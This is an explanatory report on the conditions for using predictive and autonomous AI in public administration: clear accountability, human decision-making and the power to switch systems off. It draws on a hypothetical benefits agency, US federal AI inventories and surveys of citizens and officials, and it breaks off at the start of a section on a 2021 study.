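# Accountability, human decision-making and the power to stop: conditions for using predictive and autonomous AI in public administration

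## Predictive and autonomous AI in government, and the people it concerns

Governments use artificial intelligence to help decide who receives a benefit, which tax returns to audit and whom the police should investigate. They also use it for many smaller tasks, such as answering routine questions. Predictive AI estimates something unknown about a person or case, such as the risk that a claim is wrong, to inform a decision. Autonomous AI makes decisions or takes actions without a person approving each one. An AI agent is an autonomous system that also plans its own steps.

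Many citizens, officials, lawmakers and courts accept predictive and autonomous AI in government only on two conditions. Someone must answer for the system by explaining and justifying its use to a body that can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences, and people must keep control of the decisions. Both conditions apply to stopping a system, because control means little if nobody can switch the system off, and an agency that has switched it off may still owe an explanation to the people it treated wrongly.

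### One agency, four arrangements

A hypothetical benefits agency handles 100,000 claims a year and pays 2,000 of them wrongly. In some of those cases the claimant lied. In others the claimant misread a form or a clerk entered the wrong rent, so a wrongly paid claim is not necessarily fraudulent. For each claim, the agency must decide whether to pay or stop the money.

In the oldest arrangement, an official decides alone. She reads the file, rings the claimant if something looks odd, applies the rules and signs. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes agencies in which such officials had ample discretion, meaning room to use their own judgement about the person in front of them. But there are too many claims to check them all thoroughly. If she and her colleagues have time to check 5,000 and pick them at random, they can expect to find about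 100 of the 2,000 errors.

The agency brings in a model, a statistical program that has learned from past claims which features tended to go with errors. It scores every claim and flags the 5,000 with the highest scores. An official opens each flagged file and decides. This arrangement is called a human in the loop because a person must act before each decision takes effect. Of the 5,000 flagged claims, 1,000 turn out to be wrongly paid.

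| | Wrongly paid | Correctly paid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,000 | 94,000 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged claims that contain an error. Here it is 1,000 out of 5,000, or 20%, so four out of five flagged claims are in order. Recall is the share of all errors that the model flags. Here it is 1,000 out of 2,000, or 50%, so half of the errors go through without a flag.

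The model still finds ten times as many errors as a random check of the same size. It raises many false alarms because errors are rare. It wrongly flags only about 4% of the correct claims, but there are 98,000 of them. The rarity of errors also makes accuracy a misleading measure in this field. The model sorts 95% of all claims correctly, but a program that never flagged anybody would sort 98% correctly.

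An agency can also let software decide by fixed rules. Lawyers and programmers turn the regulations into instructions (if income is above this line, pay nothing), and the computer applies them to every claim without making predictions or involving an official. Bovens and Zouridis called the result a system-level bureaucracy because system analysts and software designers take over as the key actors. Zouridis and colleagues later listed tax departments, social security agencies and the bodies that collect traffic fines among the places where it arose.

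Whether rule-based software counts as AI depends on the definition. The White House Office of Management and Budget's 2025 memorandum setting rules for AI in federal agencies, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, excludes software whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote. Some experts exclude it too, according to the OECD chapter *How artificial intelligence is accelerating the digital government journey*. Rule-based software still belongs in the comparison because a claimant who loses a payment to it has dealt with no official and will want to know who is responsible for the rule.

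Finally, the agency can hand the work to an AI agent. The agent reads the claim, finds a gap in the income record, requests payroll data from the employer, writes to the claimant, assesses the reply, stops the payment and sends the letter. The agent itself decides to request payroll data in this case. The United Arab Emirates already has a programme to bring agents into government work.

Real systems do not always fit one of these categories, so it helps to treat autonomy as a matter of degree. Huang, Gil-Garcia and Gascó-Hernández (2024), in *Exploring the Complexity of AI Applications in the Public Sector*, define it by how much humans control and oversee a system while it runs. They rate predictive policing low in autonomy because officers usually examine and approve the results. Aidan, the US Department of Education's student aid chatbot, rates high because staff do not review most of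 its replies before they are sent.

On this definition, the technology alone does not determine whether a system is predictive or autonomous. If the invented agency kept its model but added an instruction to stop payment on every flagged claim, the predictions would be no more or less accurate. But the system would become autonomous AI, and 4,000 people with correct claims would lose their money before anyone had opened their files.

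### What agencies use AI for, and how much

The United States publishes a yearly inventory of AI in its federal agencies. The 2025 edition contains 3,611 uses, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). FedScoop's *The US government's annual tally of AI uses is on its way* gives 2,133 for 2024 and roughly 700 for 2023, so the total grew by about 69% in the latest year. (GovExec reports growth of 105%, but it starts from a lower 2024 figure of 1,757.)

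Some of that growth comes from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the whole increase. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said the agency had mostly changed what it reports. Many of the uses in the inventory are also not in operation. AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, an independent reconstruction of OMB's data file, counts 1,479 uses not yet deployed, 440 pilots, 1,040 in operation and 314 retired. The site is little known, but its totals agree with those that FedScoop and others took from the same file.

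Most of the entries bear little resemblance to the benefits example. Science is the largest category, followed by administration and IT, and only 56 uses are listed under benefits processing, although agencies left the category blank for many systems. Some agencies have uses closer to the invented model. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, about half of its total, support services and benefits, according to the think tank Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The tax service had 225 AI uses by December 2025, including models that help select its workload, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026).

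OMB classifies AI as high-impact when its output serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety. Agencies put 445 uses, or 12% of the inventory, in this category. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it determines eligibility for benefits or detects fraud against a government service, so the invented agency's model would seem to qualify.

The system might still escape the high-impact label, because an official makes the final decision and the agency could argue that the score is therefore not a principal basis for it. OMB allows for the label whether or not a human oversees the decision, but agencies have some discretion, and they classified 110 uses as presumed high-impact but not actually so. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, told FedScoop that she finds the definition extremely narrow. At the Small Business Administration,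 managers and the inspector general still disagree about whether a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans is high-impact. The inspector general found that the pilot was missing from the agency's inventory, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*. Managers said that it was not high-impact even though it might flag loans as fraudulent.

The inventory also omits, by design, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and national security uses elsewhere. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lets agencies certify that they use certain common commercial products without describing each use, unless the use is high-impact. This exemption covers a lot of AI use, since an official put the number of AI users across government at over 3.4 million in May 2026, according to FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating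 records, memo says*. The count also becomes outdated quickly. The FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026, and later that year its chief AI officer spoke of 139 approved ones, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). It is therefore safest to read 3,611 as a count of the uses civilian agencies reported, which may leave out others by choice or oversight.

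Less data is available for other countries. In the OECD's 2023 index of digital government, 70% of countries had used AI to improve internal processes and 33% had used it to design or carry out policy. The index did not cover the United States or Germany and predates most of today's agents.

### Who has something to lose

The people whose cases the system handles have the most at stake. In the invented agency, 4,000 claimants a year come under suspicion although their payments are correct. They may lose rent money while an official investigates, or spend weeks proving that their payments were correct. The 1,000 errors that the model misses can also hurt claimants, if the agency discovers an honest mistake years later and demands all the money back. Benefit claimants generally cannot switch to another provider, as customers who dislike a company's software often can. The OECD argues that governments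 owe the public a greater duty of care than companies do, above all in areas such as welfare, fraud prevention and immigration.

Front-line officials risk losing their discretion while still being held responsible for mistakes. They may be blamed for harming a claimant if they follow a wrong score, or for losing public money if they ignore a correct one. Kersing (2026), in *The Digital Welfare State*, studied the effects of data-driven government in Rotterdam's welfare system on benefit recipients, front-line staff and local politicians together, which makes sense because a change in how the office works affects all of them.

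Managers answer for budgets and backlogs. If they give up the model, they go back to finding 100 errors where it found 1,000. If they keep it, they may have to sign the impact assessment, since OMB requires a signature from the official who accepts the risk of a high-impact system. Ministers are less involved in running these systems but more exposed to the public. They can lose office over a system they have never seen, but the OECD also counts inaction among the risks that governments have to manage.

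Suppliers have contracts, reputation and trade secrets at stake. Brookings found that they are involved in 72% of the deployed federal uses for which agencies gave details of development. An agency that buys its model may not be able to inspect it. OMB requires agencies without access to the code or the data to test the system from outside, for instance by submitting queries and studying the outputs.

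Courts and auditors risk losing their ability to check decisions made with AI. Brookings points out that when an ordinary database query gives an odd result, an administrator can trace the logic step by step, but an AI system's reasoning may be hard to explain or even reproduce. Auditors also have little to examine if they find no records.

Unions defend their members' jobs as well as their judgement, and the worry about jobs is plausible because, according to Brookings, the US administration has explicitly linked AI to cuts in the federal workforce. Campaign groups often act for people who do not know that a model scored them. These groups rely on public records to find such systems, so an omission like the missing fraud pilot hinders them more than it hinders an inspector general, who can ask the agency directly.

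### What "precondition" means

A precondition is a requirement that an agency must meet before it uses a system and throughout its use. Meeting it does not by itself justify using the system. The invented agency could name a responsible director and have officials carefully read all 5,000 flagged files, yet still be running a model that costs more than it saves or that the law forbids. An agency that meets a precondition at launch can also fail it later, because rules and claimants change and the only analyst who could explain the model may leave.

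A preference is weaker than a precondition because an agency can drop it when meeting it costs too much. Suppose the agency's budget shrinks and it can no longer pay officials to read 5,000 files. If human review is only a preference, a manager may drop it to save money, but if it is a precondition, the manager has to find the money, flag fewer claims or turn the model off. Speed and cost still matter, but only in deciding how to meet the requirement and whether the system is worth having with that requirement in place.

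OMB's rules for high-impact AI are mostly preconditions. An agency must test the system and complete an impact assessment before deployment, keep monitoring it afterwards, and safely discontinue any use that does not comply. Small, time-limited pilots are exempt under certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer may also waive a requirement for a particular system if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, renew it every year and report it to OMB. Even with these checks, a waiver for operational reasons is harder to reconcile with a precondition than one for safety, and looks more like a trade-off.

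OMB gave agencies until April 2026 to comply or stop. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about managing risk. Of 445 high-impact uses, AI Analytics counted 16 with an established appeals process and 317 for which the agency had not answered the question. A blank field does not prove that a safeguard is missing, many of the 445 uses were not yet in operation, and agencies began publishing these inventories before the deadline. But some of the gaps are real. The inspector general for tax administration examined five deployed high-impact uses at the tax service and found that two had no documented impact assessment and only one had records of data-quality testing. The service agreed to finish its assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline.

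## What citizens, officials and managers ask for before AI is adopted

Researchers have asked citizens, officials and managers what they would want before a government adopts AI. Most of the answers were that AI may help, but a person should make the decision and be accountable for the result. It is harder to establish how firmly people hold this view when it means spending more time or money, or accepting less accurate results.

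### A line at benefit decisions

Between June and August 2025, Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on AI in British public services for *Fault Lines* (2026), including practitioners, policymakers and staff of charities and similar bodies. They studied how councils turn national principles into practice, focusing on services for children with special educational needs. They recruited participants mainly through their own contacts and interviewed no claimants or parents, so the study reports informed opinions but doesn't show how common they are.

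One participant, speaking for an organisation as "we", ruled out AI "at the moment" in any decision that affects benefit payments or claims, so that position could change. Another did not want AI to make decisions that depend on understanding a person's situation. It is unclear whether the first participant's objection covers the invented benefits agency, where an official decides every flagged claim but the model determines whose file an official opens. A person who rejects AI for "any" decision-making purpose may reject that use too.

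The second participant described a social worker who used Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to summarise an assessment. The social worker read the summary and noticed that it was completely different from the assessment. The participant said that if the social worker had missed this, the person in her care might not have received the right care plan.

Lyu and colleagues treat this near miss as powerful support for keeping a human in the loop. It also shows how hard it is to know which steps need human review. Copilot only produced a summary, which looks like a clerical task. A council that required human approval only for decisions could have let the error through, because whoever approved the care plan might have relied on the summary. Interviews can also collect only the near misses that somebody caught.

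Participants were less sure who answers for such errors. They described a "liability mismatch", in which the people formally responsible for overseeing AI lack the authority or ability to act. A council may have to answer for a tool that only its supplier can change, and one participant complained that suppliers do not always act promptly on councils' feedback. On this view, the person named as responsible also needs the power to fix the problem.

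Some participants worried more about delay than about AI. One called inertia the biggest risk. Another pointed out that an organisation can monitor a tool for bias but cannot see the bias in a person's thinking. That participant also wanted councils to review each tool a year after launch to see whether anything had changed, which comes close to asking for a regular decision on whether to keep using it.

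### How much human control citizens want

For *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025), Baumann, Urman and colleagues asked two samples of Swiss adults the same questions, one before OpenAI released ChatGPT and one after. They surveyed 1,514 people in January and February 2022 and 1,488 in July and August 2023, and weighted both samples to represent the population.

The survey asked people to choose the "optimal way" to make each of seven decisions: detecting fake news, setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, diagnosing a patient, choosing whom to interview for a job, ending a medical treatment and releasing a prisoner. These are the averages across all seven.

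| Best way to make the decision | Early 2022 | Summer 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides alone | 7.9% | 6.7% |
| AI decides, a human always checks | 30.0% | 26.1% |
| A human decides, AI advises | 42.1% | 40.6% |
| A human decides without AI | 18.0% | 25.5% |
| Don't know | 2.0% | 1.1% |

In both years most people wanted a human to make the decision, with or without advice from AI, and their share rose from about 60% to 66%. Support grew for leaving AI out altogether and fell for letting AI decide while a human checks, which is roughly what many people mean by human oversight. Baumann and colleagues also found that the share who considered it "not acceptable at all" for an AI system to make the decision rose from 24% to 30%.

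The averages don't show how much answers differed between decisions. In 2023, about 40% of respondents wanted only humans involved in the most serious decisions, such as prisoner release. Only about 3% accepted AI without human oversight for decisions to end a treatment.

The survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change, because much else happened in those 17 months and the researchers questioned different people each time. It is also only partly about government, since prisoner release is the only one of the seven decisions that clearly belongs to the state.

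In the three studies reported in *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence in public sector decisions?* (Haesevoets, Verschuere and Van Severen, 2024), UK respondents wanted AI to have considerably less weight in public decisions than politicians, citizens or human experts. They preferred AI to advise these people rather than decide by itself, and found it more suitable for decisions with little ideological content. Few wanted to exclude AI completely, and the researchers describe respondents as sceptical but open to its involvement.

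These results fit the wider literature. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes published between 2011 and 2025, 21 of them about public administration. A recurring demand across those 21 was that AI be transparent and understandable, be limited to routine tasks, and not replace human accountability and presence. In a German experiment by Starke and Lünich (2020), people considered AI less legitimate than human decision-makers, but the gap narrowed when AI supported a human. They consistently judged fully autonomous decisions illegitimate.

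Public acceptance also depends heavily on the task. In a Japanese experiment, people trusted a government chatbot more for questions about sorting waste than for advice to parents (Aoki 2020, also summarised by Biały and colleagues). Boudreaux and colleagues (2024) found that over 80% of Americans supported risk-assessment technology in emergencies such as hurricanes. Fewer than 45% supported using it to predict who might commit a violent crime, and 36% supported using it to predict who might break immigration law. An agency therefore cannot take approval of one system as approval of the next, even if both use the same kind of model.

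Trust in the government itself matters too. For *Exploring citizens' stances on AI in public services*, researchers showed 20 people in Norway a prototype of an AI-enabled welfare service and found them generally positive. They attributed this to high trust in government, a fair balance between individual and collective benefit, and the reassurance of transparency and humans in the loop. The sample was small and the setting favourable, but the finding suggests that a safeguard that reassures people in one country may leave people in another suspicious.

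### Appeals and the ability to go back

No published study seems to have asked the same people about accountability, human decision-making and the power to stop AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2025) comes closest. It is based on answers from 1,198 of the 1,201 people recruited in the UK through the online panel Prolific.

Each person read three short descriptions of government work, one about taxes, one about welfare benefits and one about assessing the risk of granting bail. For each topic, the researchers assigned one of five versions at random:

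- Humans do the work, as they do now.
- AI does routine work and brings benefits such as greater efficiency.
- AI brings the same benefits, but the state comes to depend on it and loses human capacity.
- AI brings the same benefits, but people cannot fully contest its decisions.
- AI brings the same benefits, but it is hard to see how it reaches its decisions.

The version about contesting decisions relates to accountability. The version about dependence relates to the power to stop AI, because an agency that no longer has trained staff cannot easily switch its system off. The experiment did not vary whether a human approves each decision.

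After each description, participants rated their trust in government and their sense of losing control on scales from 1 to 7. One statement about control was "decisions that affect my life are made by anonymous forces beyond my control". Participants also said whether the state should use more AI, less AI or about as much as now.

Reading about AI and its benefits raised average trust from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also raised the sense of lost control by 0.36 points from 4.14. The three versions that described a drawback raised that sense much further, to between 5.36 and 5.43, and lowered trust below its level in the all-human version. Between 66% and 71% of the people who read these three versions wanted less AI.

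The three drawbacks had similar effects, so the experiment gives no reason to think that people care more about appeals than about being able to reverse course. Wuttke and colleagues show that people react badly when they learn that these safeguards are missing, but they did not test whether putting them in place would win people over. No version described AI with a working appeals process, or an agency that keeps enough staff to take the work back. In a Belgian experiment by Kleizen and colleagues (2023), described in the review by Biały and colleagues, general information about ethical AI did little to increase citizens' trust or support. Their existing views of government, AI and privacy mattered more.

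The size of the effects is also a reason for some caution. People read each description for perhaps a minute and then gave noticeably different answers about who controls their lives. Opinions that change this easily in an experiment may easily change back.

### Why each group asks

Many of citizens' objections to AI concern how it reaches decisions, even if the decisions are good. Haesevoets and colleagues distinguish three sources of legitimacy. Input legitimacy comes from giving people a say, throughput legitimacy from a fair process and output legitimacy from good results. Their respondents credited AI, like human experts, mostly with output legitimacy. They seem to see AI as a kind of expert that may make good decisions but doesn't give people a say in them.

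People also want someone to understand their circumstances. In a US online experiment by Lee (2018), participants judged human and algorithmic decisions similarly when the task was scheduling or assigning work. When the task was hiring or evaluating workers, they found the algorithm less fair and thought being evaluated by a machine was dehumanising. Lee studied workplaces, but a claimant with an unusual rent arrangement has much the same problem as a job applicant with an unusual career. One practitioner told Lyu and colleagues that parents most fear that the nuance of their child will get lost and all support plans will start to look the same. This is also a legal concern, because the law requires those plans to fit the individual child.

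Explaining the decision does not fully meet these concerns. In a study in Germany, Aljuneidi and colleagues (2024) found that more detailed explanations made automated decisions seem fairer but did not make people more willing to use the system again. They suggested that more human involvement and a way to appeal might help. An explanation does not restore a claimant's payments, and she may care more about getting somebody to review her case.

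Officials share some of these worries, since they often know things about a case that no form records. Berman, De Fine Licht and Carlsson (2024) interviewed Swedish public-sector professionals about AI that assesses how much support jobseekers need. Most reacted negatively because they could not see how the system worked or interpret it, and had little say in its introduction. The researchers also found that pressure for efficiency often overrode ethical considerations, which contributed to decisions that did not always serve the jobseekers.

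British council staff also feared for their jobs, according to Lyu and colleagues. A caseworker who insists on human decisions may therefore be protecting claimants, her own job or both, and researchers cannot always tell which from an interview.

Giraldi, Rossi and Rudawska (2024) found that Italian civil servants viewed AI positively and expected it to assist rather than replace them. That expectation may explain much of their goodwill, which could disappear if an agency later used the same tools to cut staff.

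For *AI adoption in public administration*, researchers asked public managers how much AI they would introduce for internal management tasks and asked other employees how much they would accept. Both groups preferred AI in a supporting role, especially for tasks that need interpersonal skill. Managers were slightly more willing to introduce AI than employees were to accept it, mainly for technical tasks. The AI would help manage these employees, so their position resembles a claimant's more than a caseworker's.

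Pevcin, Hržica and Debelak (2025), in *Navigating the Automation–Augmentation Paradox*, studied two groups of ten local-government managers, one in organisations without AI and one where at least some managers had begun to use it. A manager in the group without AI asked, if an AI-generated budget contains a mistake, "am I still the one accountable?" Another wondered whether staff would still see a manager as a leader if everyone took guidance from a system. A third expected better forecasts but worried that superiors would use AI to control managers.

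In the second group, a manager welcomed help with sorting job applications but insisted that "the final say must always stay with me". Most of this group used AI for small tasks such as drafting text, and one reported that data protection risks had kept AI out of budgeting. Their confidence that they remain in charge comes from using AI lightly, and they might lose it if they used a system that ranks thousands of claims.

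City managers in Australia and the United States also told Yigitcanlar, Agdas and Degirmenci (2023) that legal uncertainty held back adoption, along with a lack of expertise, biased data and concerns about accountability. In Britain, one of Lyu and colleagues' interviewees stressed that a public authority must be able to show a return on its spending, and found this hard to do for AI. So a manager may refuse a system because nobody can prove that it saves money, even if it has a named owner and a human reviewer.

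Managers who want legal cover do not always prefer human judgement. In a survey experiment in *How Ensembling AI and Public Managers Improves Decision-Making*, 538 public managers gave equal weight to advice from AI and from humans when hiring. When reminded that discrimination is unlawful, they sometimes gave AI's advice more weight. A manager who fears an accusation of bias may find a score easier to defend than a colleague's impression. The experiment concerned advice, not final decisions, but it suggests that some managers want a human in charge only while that is the safer option for them.

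### Whether people would give the conditions up

None of the experiments described here measures how much speed or accuracy people would give up to keep human control, so they can't show whether people consider it a precondition or only a preference. Researchers could test this by offering claimants a choice between a decision today from software that gets 2% of cases wrong and a decision in six weeks from an official who gets 4% wrong, then varying the delays and error rates to see who changes their mind.

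The Swiss survey asked which way of making decisions was best, so respondents who preferred human decisions might still accept an alternative. The quarter who wanted no AI at all in 2023 came closest to stating a precondition, because they chose the option "only a human should make such decisions". They were not told what those human decisions would cost.

The experiment by Wuttke and colleagues comes a little closer to testing this trade-off, because every version of its text about AI mentioned benefits. Among people who also read about a drawback, most asked for less AI, but around three in ten did not. When the text mentioned only benefits, people on average trusted the government more but felt less in control, so they seem willing to give up some control for a service that works better. This evidence suggests that the conditions are firm requirements for some people and strong preferences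 for many others.

Other experiments suggest that people care strongly about accuracy and about their own results. Biały and colleagues describe a US study in which Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019) found that participants put accuracy above equality in high-stakes predictions. In another, by Wang, Harper and Zhu (2020), people rated an algorithm as fairer when it predicted in their favour, even when the researchers had described it as biased against certain groups. Neither study compared algorithms with human decision-makers. The second still raises a problem for all the surveys, because respondents do not know whether the decision will go for or against them. A claimant who is paid within a minute may never miss having an official decide, but one of the 4,000 whom the invented agency wrongly flags probably will.

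The behaviour of staff suggests that they, too, sometimes set aside their conditions for using AI. Participants told Lyu and colleagues that council employees were secretly putting sensitive case notes into ChatGPT, against national guidance. One said that council traffic to ChatGPT had increased by well over a thousand users a month. These employees may not be the ones who call for clear accountability, and many had no approved tool or training. But an employee who pastes a case file into a public chatbot to save time has put speed ahead of settling who is accountable for the result.

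According to a summary by the company OwnYourAI, the academic study *Balancing Automation and Discretion* varied both the stakes of a decision and how humans and AI share the work. The statistical analysis found no significant effects on how fair citizens thought the process was or on their attitude to adopting it. In interviews, however, citizens said they valued meaningful human involvement. Perhaps people endorse human involvement when asked about it but hardly notice it when judging a particular case. The study may also have been too small to detect a real effect, so it is weak evidence either way.

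About 7% of the Swiss answers in 2023 favoured AI deciding alone. In the United States, Kim and Peng (2024) found a general preference for human judges, but members of racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI in judging more than the majority did. People who expect officials to treat them unfairly have less reason to insist on a human decision and may need protection from it. Guaranteeing human review would do little for them unless the reviewers are also checked.

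The news site Tech Monitor reports a 2020 survey by Spain's IE University in which 51% of Europeans favoured replacing some of their members of parliament with an algorithm. The question invited people to judge their politicians, so some of that 51% may have been expressing annoyance with parliament more than confidence in AI. The result does not show that half of Europe wants software to decide benefit claims.

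The same difficulty affects hypothetical questions in general, because people compare AI with whatever alternative they have in mind. In the British experiment, 45% of those who read about all-human services wanted the state to use more AI, compared with 23% of those who read about AI with benefits. Wuttke and colleagues take this to mean that the second description had already satisfied much of the demand. If so, the difference is little guide to approval, because the two groups had different ideas of how much AI the state already uses.

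Few respondents have much experience to draw on, as Wuttke and colleagues note that direct contact with AI-enabled government services is still rare. Respondents to the Swiss survey were told to think of voice assistants, self-driving cars and similar systems. Someone who answered with Alexa in mind was not really judging an agent that requests payroll data from an employer and stops a payment on its own.

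## What makes accountability clear

People who ask for accountable AI can mean different things. A claimant may want a named person to complain to, a journalist the source code, and a lawyer someone to sue. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, compared the word "accountability" to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and defined it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

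The actor can be an official or an organisation. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. If a claimant takes the invented benefits agency to a tribunal, the agency has to show why it stopped her payment. The judge can ask why the official believed the score and order the agency to pay.

Bovens holds that an actor is accountable only if it may face consequences, because otherwise it is only providing information. Some scholars require only reporting and debate. For Bovens, the possibility of a consequence is enough, so an agency that passes its audit has still been accountable. The consequence can be informal, such as bad publicity, and it can come from someone other than the forum. Many ombudsmen, for example, can only expose a failure and leave parliament to press the minister. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, agrees that "if there is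 no sanction, then there is no accountability", but he sees sanctions as a means of getting the system improved.

### Where AI gets in the way

*Accountable Artificial Intelligence* (Busuioc, 2020) divides accountability into three phases (information, explanation and consequences) and examines what can go wrong in each when officials decide with the help of an algorithm.

The forum first needs to know what happened. Some models use deep learning, a technique that uses many layers of calculation to learn which features of the data matter. Even the engineers who built such a model may see its inputs and outputs without knowing why it produced those outputs. Other models are simple enough to read, but their suppliers keep them secret. Busuioc treats these as separate problems, since publishing the code of a model that nobody can understand doesn't make it understandable.

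The forum then needs reasons it can question. One technical remedy is to build a second, simpler model that imitates the first and use it to explain the first model's decisions. But the imitation is approximate and may rely on different variables, so a claimant could receive an explanation that has little to do with why the model flagged her. Busuioc would rather have governments use models people can understand directly. She cites research in which models with two or three features predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial tool for American courts that uses 137. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that a simple model would do as well on benefit claims.

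A full explanation also has to cover what people did. When the invented agency flags 5,000 claims, it accepts 4,000 false alarms to find 1,000 errors. Busuioc argues that such trade-offs are political, even though they often go unnoticed in a technical design. Somebody also has to explain how the official used the score, because people tend to follow automated advice too readily. If an official stopped a payment mainly because the score was high, an accurate description of the model explains only part of the decision.

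Consequences depend on both earlier phases. A claimant who doesn't know that a model flagged her cannot challenge the flag, and the agency never learns of the mistake. A court could still order the agency to pay her, but if nobody can find out what went wrong, the agency will not know what to fix and may repeat the mistake with other claimants.

### Four safeguards without an answer

Suppose the invented agency has four sensible safeguards. It establishes responsibility by putting a conscientious director in charge of the model. It provides transparency by publishing the code and the error rates. It ensures traceability by logging every score, model version and decision, so staff can reconstruct any case. A statute creates legal liability by requiring the agency to pay a fixed sum to anyone whose money it wrongly stops.

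A claimant then loses her payment for two months, receives the fixed sum and asks why this happened. The agency has all four safeguards, but it is still not accountable, and nobody has to answer her question. The fixed sum has settled her claim, so no court will hear it. No auditor reads the logs, and the director reports to nobody about the model.

Each of these still supports accountability. Logs give a forum evidence, and liability often leads to questions in court. Bovens calls open government a prerequisite for accountability, but says it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Responsibility is the easiest to confuse with accountability, and Bovens notes that several languages, including Dutch, do not distinguish between the two.

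Control is also different from accountability. A minister who can order the director to switch the model off has control over it, even if nobody explains anything. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, along with orders, budgets and laws. An agency can therefore meet one of the public's two conditions and fail the other.

### What "clear" adds

Accountability is clear when people can tell in advance who the actor is, which forum the actor answers to, what standard the forum will apply and what consequences can follow. Without this clarity, accountability can exist but be hard to use. For example, a claimant might have a right to an explanation but spend months finding out who must provide it.

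The standard matters because public bodies usually answer to several forums at once, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. Courts assess legality, auditors spending and management, professional bodies good practice, and politicians and campaign groups whatever concerns their supporters. Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, sees agreeing on a standard as part of accountability itself, which involves the need for "formulating and applying normative standards for assessing conduct".

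The dispute over COMPAS shows what happens when an agency doesn't choose a definition of fairness in advance. Busuioc recounts how journalists at ProPublica compared the tool's predictions with who actually reoffended and concluded that it was biased against Black defendants. The tool's developer defended it using a different definition of fairness. Computer scientists then showed that a risk score cannot satisfy both definitions at once, so each side could be right by its own standard. Courts were already using the scores in sentencing. If an agency had chosen a definition beforehand, it could at least have been held to that definition.

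The actor held accountable can be a named person, a role or an institution. Bovens considers individual accountability the fairest way for a forum to assign blame, because it judges people by what they did. But a named person may leave, and claimants can't be expected to keep track of staff changes. A role, such as director of fraud and error, outlasts its holder and gives outsiders a place to start, but the holder may be blamed for decisions made by predecessors or subordinates. An institution is the easiest to find and can afford to compensate people, but everyone who works there can use it to avoid personal responsibility.

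An agency can owe claimants an answer and compensation as an institution and, at the same time, make whoever holds a particular role answerable for the model and hold individuals to account for their own conduct. The person in that role also needs enough authority to change or stop the system, or the agency will have the "liability mismatch" that British practitioners described.

*Accountability*, guidance from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, applies the idea across a system's life. During design, agencies should consider whether the system fits the discretion that the law gives the decision-maker and whether that person will be able to override it. Once the system is running, they should consider what the decision-maker needs to know about its limits and what records of the reasoning to keep. They should also settle how to review and test the system again if its use changes, which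 matters because an agency may approve a tool for sorting letters and later use it to sort people.

The Australian guidance, however, does not make accountability clear enough. It keeps "the agency itself, or the relevant decision-maker" accountable without specifying which, and it only recommends that agencies consider these mechanisms. It calls for records that help people contest decisions, but it does not assign each duty to a forum or set a consequence for neglecting it.

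### Many hands, some of them outside government

Even a careful forum may struggle to find out who did what. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. Decisions pass through many people, some of whom leave before their ideas turn out badly, so an organisation's conduct can result from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". In the invented agency, an analyst picks the training data, an engineer adjusts the model, a budget officer limits the checks to 5,000 files, a manager sets daily targets and an official stops the payment. Each can truthfully say that somebody else contributed to the outcome.

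Philosophers ask whether there are harms of this kind for which nobody can fairly be blamed. Accountability requires less than blame does, because a forum can make the director explain what all five people did before anyone decides who was at fault.

Accountability is harder to make clear when some of the people responsible work for a supplier. Busuioc points out that an agency that cannot inspect or change the model it bought depends on the supplier to report faults, although doing so could cost the supplier money and damage its reputation. Officials without technical training are likely to accept the model's scores without question. Busuioc argues that this does not excuse managers, because they chose the product and have a duty to buy tools that let them give reasons to citizens.

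Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements*, set out what a contract would need to secure for this to be possible:

- The system logs its inputs, outputs and reasons, together with the model version, and auditors can see the records.
- The records attribute each action to a human role or a part of the system.
- Officials can override, suspend or disable its recommendations.
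- The supplier tells users when the system's behaviour changes, and the contract sets out how updates get approved.

They suggest making the most important of these mandatory and testing them with real users before accepting delivery. One of their examples is a case-handling system in which an official can override every recommendation and the log records both the recommendation and the final decision. At the invented agency, an auditor could use such a log to see how often officials disagree with the model, and might become suspicious if they never did.

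Abbasi and colleagues derived their list from existing research and have not tested it in actual purchases, so it is unknown whether suppliers would agree to these terms or what they would charge. A contract also gives rights to the agency, not to claimants. The supplier answers to the agency, which answers to the public, so a right to inspect the model helps claimants only if the agency uses it.

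### When a score becomes part of the rules

Governments often respond to criticism of a predictive system by saying that a human makes the final decision. *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making* (Gualdi and Cordella, 2021) examines two cases in which a human did make the final decision, but this left much unexplained.

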